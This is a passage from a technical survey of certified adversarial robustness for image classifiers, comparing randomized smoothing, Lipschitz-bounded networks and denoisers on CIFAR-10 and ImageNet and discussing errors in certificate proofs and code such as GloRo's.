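Their second change uses the base classifier's slope. The usual certificate allows for a base classifier whose probabilities jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary. If those probabilities have a slope of at most L, the worst case is instead a ramp of width 1/L. When the smoothed probability is one half, the limit on how fast Φ⁻¹(p) can change falls from 1/σ to

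L · (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1) / φ(0).

With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the limit falls from 8.33 to 7.04, so the radius grows by about 18% for inputs near an even vote. The improvement shrinks as the vote becomes more decisive. It also shrinks with more noise, and at σ = 0.5 it is only about 1%.

In a CIFAR-10 test with σ = 0.12, the adjusted certified accuracy was closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard certified accuracy was. However, Delattre and colleagues call the adjusted radius an approximation, not a guarantee. They estimated L by gradient search, which can miss the steepest slope. The slopes they list come from searches within 0.15 of an image, whereas noise with σ = 0.12 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7. They also attacked the base network instead of the smoothed classifier, so they expect the accuracy under attack to be slightly too high. The attack may therefore account for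 part of the original gap between standard certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Choosing σ only to maximise certified accuracy may not give the best practical defence. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks, which use only the answers the system returns. They found that the settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy.

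### Comparing the methods at a radius of 0.5

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for ℓ2 changes of length 0.5. The adversarially trained network is from Rice and colleagues, who used a budget of 128/255, or 0.502. LipNeXt is the largest version that Hu and colleagues trained with generated images, and its certified accuracy is for a slightly smaller radius. The first two smoothed classifiers are from Cohen and colleagues and from Salman and colleagues. The diffusion denoiser and the per-query system are from Sun and colleagues. All three fixed-noise rows use σ = 0.25.

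| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Cost per image, with any certificate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | | None | One pass |
| Adversarial training | | 71.6% | None | One pass |
| Lipschitz-bounded (LipNeXt) | 92.7% | | 55.8% at 0.42 | One pass |
| Fixed noise, noise training | 75% | Below 57% | 43% | 100,000 passes |
| Fixed noise, adversarial training | 72% | | 56% | 100,000 passes |
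| Fixed noise, diffusion denoiser | 86.6% | | 57.0% | 14.1 seconds |
| Per-query noise (dual smoothing) | 70.5% | | 45.3% | 22.6 seconds |
| Purification (DiffPure) | 93.3% | | None | Many denoising steps |

"None" means that the method provides no certificate. An empty cell does not mean that nobody has measured the quantity.

Adversarial training has the highest robustness figure, but 71.6% is an upper bound, and a stronger attack would probably lower it. The smoothed classifier with the diffusion denoiser is guaranteed at least 57.0% accuracy under attack, apart from sampling error, and might keep more than 71.6%, so the table cannot show which is more robust. Attacking the smoothed classifier directly would help, because it would give an upper bound to compare with 71.6%.

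LipNeXt and the denoiser can be compared more closely because both figures are certified. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so the denoiser's classifier must certify at least 57.0% at a radius of 0.42, slightly more than LipNeXt. But LipNeXt's clean accuracy is six points higher, and it needs one pass through the network, while the denoiser's classifier has to process 10,000 noisy copies of the input.

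LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 2.5 points below the ordinary network's, but LipNeXt had the advantage of 512 million weights and of training on generated images as well as real ones. A version with half as many weights and no generated images had a clean accuracy of 85.0%, ten points below the ordinary network. The denoiser's classifier is almost nine points below the ordinary network. Dual smoothing is almost 25 points below, because it uses higher noise for some images to certify larger radii.

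DiffPure loses only about two points of clean accuracy, but clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The usual ℓ∞ attack reduced its accuracy to 41.8%. Converting between the norms makes that figure an upper bound on its accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, but its accuracy at 0.5 could be much higher.

Clean accuracy also depends on how much robustness the developer trains for. Salman and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers at the same noise level, 0.25, with different attack budgets. The next table shows one such series.

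| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 77% | 65% | 51% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 64% | 53% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 59% | 53% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 53% | 49% | 46% | 42% |

Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by three points and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by two points. The next increase lowered clean accuracy by ten more points and did not improve certified accuracy at radius 0.5, although it did at 0.75. The last increase lowered every figure. A fair comparison therefore has to use the clean and certified accuracy of a single model, not the best of each from different models.

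The published figure for a Lipschitz-bounded network at a radius of exactly 0.5 is hard to rely on. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) list SLL, an earlier design, with 81.4% clean and 49.9% certified accuracy. They also list a second set of results for SLL and say that they evaluated every method at two noise levels, although SLL's certificate involves no noise. In the same table, they list certificates of radius 1.5 at σ = 0.25 for Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, which would require about seven billion unanimous votes per image under the standard formula.

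### When certificates are wrong

Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy because they rely on random sampling. At the usual 0.1% error rate, false certificates should inflate the figure by at most about 0.1 percentage points on average. The size of the test set usually matters more. Delattre and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images, and a measured accuracy of 50% on that many images has a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

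The 0.1% error rate matters more if an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly, because each attempt draws fresh noise and has a new chance of an unlucky sample. If the chance of a false certificate were the full 0.1% each time, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 attempts. A system could reduce this risk by limiting repeated queries or using a lower error rate.

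The error rate is also correct only if the statistical analysis is correct. Delattre and colleagues found that two earlier papers had divided the permitted error incorrectly when using the longer radius formula. Giving half of the permitted error to the leading class and half to the runner-up isn't enough, because the same votes also determine which class is the runner-up.

Mistakes in a proof can have larger effects. Dhar and colleagues build a network from blocks that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and state that the whole stack does too. This doesn't follow, because the constants of stacked blocks multiply. For ten blocks the product is 1,024, which would justify only radii 512 times smaller than their formula gives. The network's true constant may be much lower than 1,024, but they would need a different argument to prove it.

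A correct theorem doesn't guarantee robustness if the code that applies it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published code for GloRo, which computes a network's Lipschitz bound and uses it to certify each prediction.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network's answers and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But the code mishandled the small weights and calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too low. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had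 certified. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

Exploiting the first flaw requires tampering with the network's weights, for example before posting the network online as a robust model. Exploiting the second requires only a specially made input. The code certified any prediction in which all the class scores were equal, although the margin is then zero and the certified radius should be too. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and the code will certify the result at any radius. Tobler and colleagues did this with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. The third flaw was that rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights to zero.

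They also identified a problem with the algorithm itself, which estimates each matrix's largest stretching factor with the power method. This method repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector, and its estimate approaches the true factor from below. If it stops too early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this because its bound approaches the true factor from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and calculates the bound from the size of all the entries.

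For a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, the true factor is 2. Starting the power method from (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Estimate | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| Second | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| Third | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping the power method at the first estimate would make the radius 26% too large, whereas Gram iteration does not overestimate it at any step. If the power method started from (0, 1), its estimate would stay at 1 and the radius would be twice the correct value. Brau and colleagues note that this concern applies to several Lipschitz-based methods.

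Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check a program against a precise statement of what it should do. The certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in its own calculations, and takes about 8 milliseconds per prediction once it has the Lipschitz bounds. On untampered networks, its results were close to those of the original code. It certified 95.74% of predictions on MNIST, compared with 95.76% for the original, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.22 points lower. The flaws therefore don't imply that GloRo's published results are badly wrong, but they matter if an attacker might supply the model or the input.

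The checked program works only for simple ReLU networks without convolutions or bias terms. On CIFAR-10, its network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141, where the largest LipNeXt reaches 81.7% without verified code. Computing the bounds for that network took hours. The proof also relies on some standard mathematical facts that Dafny did not check, and it assumes the network itself uses exact arithmetic. Murray's later work on rounding errors deals with this assumption.

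### Guarantees that hold on average

The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* deliberately allows some false certificates so that it needs much less computation. It replaces the standard certificate with a quick test. An image might pass, for example, if the network's highest probability on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold.

The developer sets the threshold using unlabelled images similar to those the system will receive, to keep false approvals below a chosen rate, such as 5% of all inputs. A false approval occurs when the test accepts an altered image even though the alteration has changed the prediction.

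The threshold has to allow for attacks. By the usual smoothing argument, an attacker who moves an image by r can raise the probability of a false approval from a to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/σ). With r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a false-approval rate of 2.7% on the calibration images could rise to 5% under attack. The developer therefore chooses a threshold that keeps the false-approval rate on the calibration images below 2.7%, with a small correction for the number of images.

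The proposal's ImageNet test used these values of r and σ. The certified share given below includes wrong predictions, since no labels are available at run time.

| Procedure | Share certified | Passes per image | Guarantee |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Standard certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each image |
| Quick test alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average |
| Quick test, then standard certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | On average |

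In each row, 50 of the passes choose the label by majority vote, so the quick test itself takes only one. Used alone, the quick test cuts the procedure's total computation by a factor of 39 but certifies 14 percentage points fewer images. Using the standard certificate as a fallback recovers those images but lowers the factor to 2.4.

The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, including those the test rejects. If 5% of a system's inputs were stop signs, an attacker could change the prediction for every stop sign, the test could approve every changed prediction, and the average rate of false approvals would still be within the limit. If the test approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false.

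The guarantee also requires the unaltered inputs to come from the same source as the calibration images, so a new camera or a change of season could invalidate it. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for the set a developer uses can be above 5%. A larger calibration set makes a large excess less likely.
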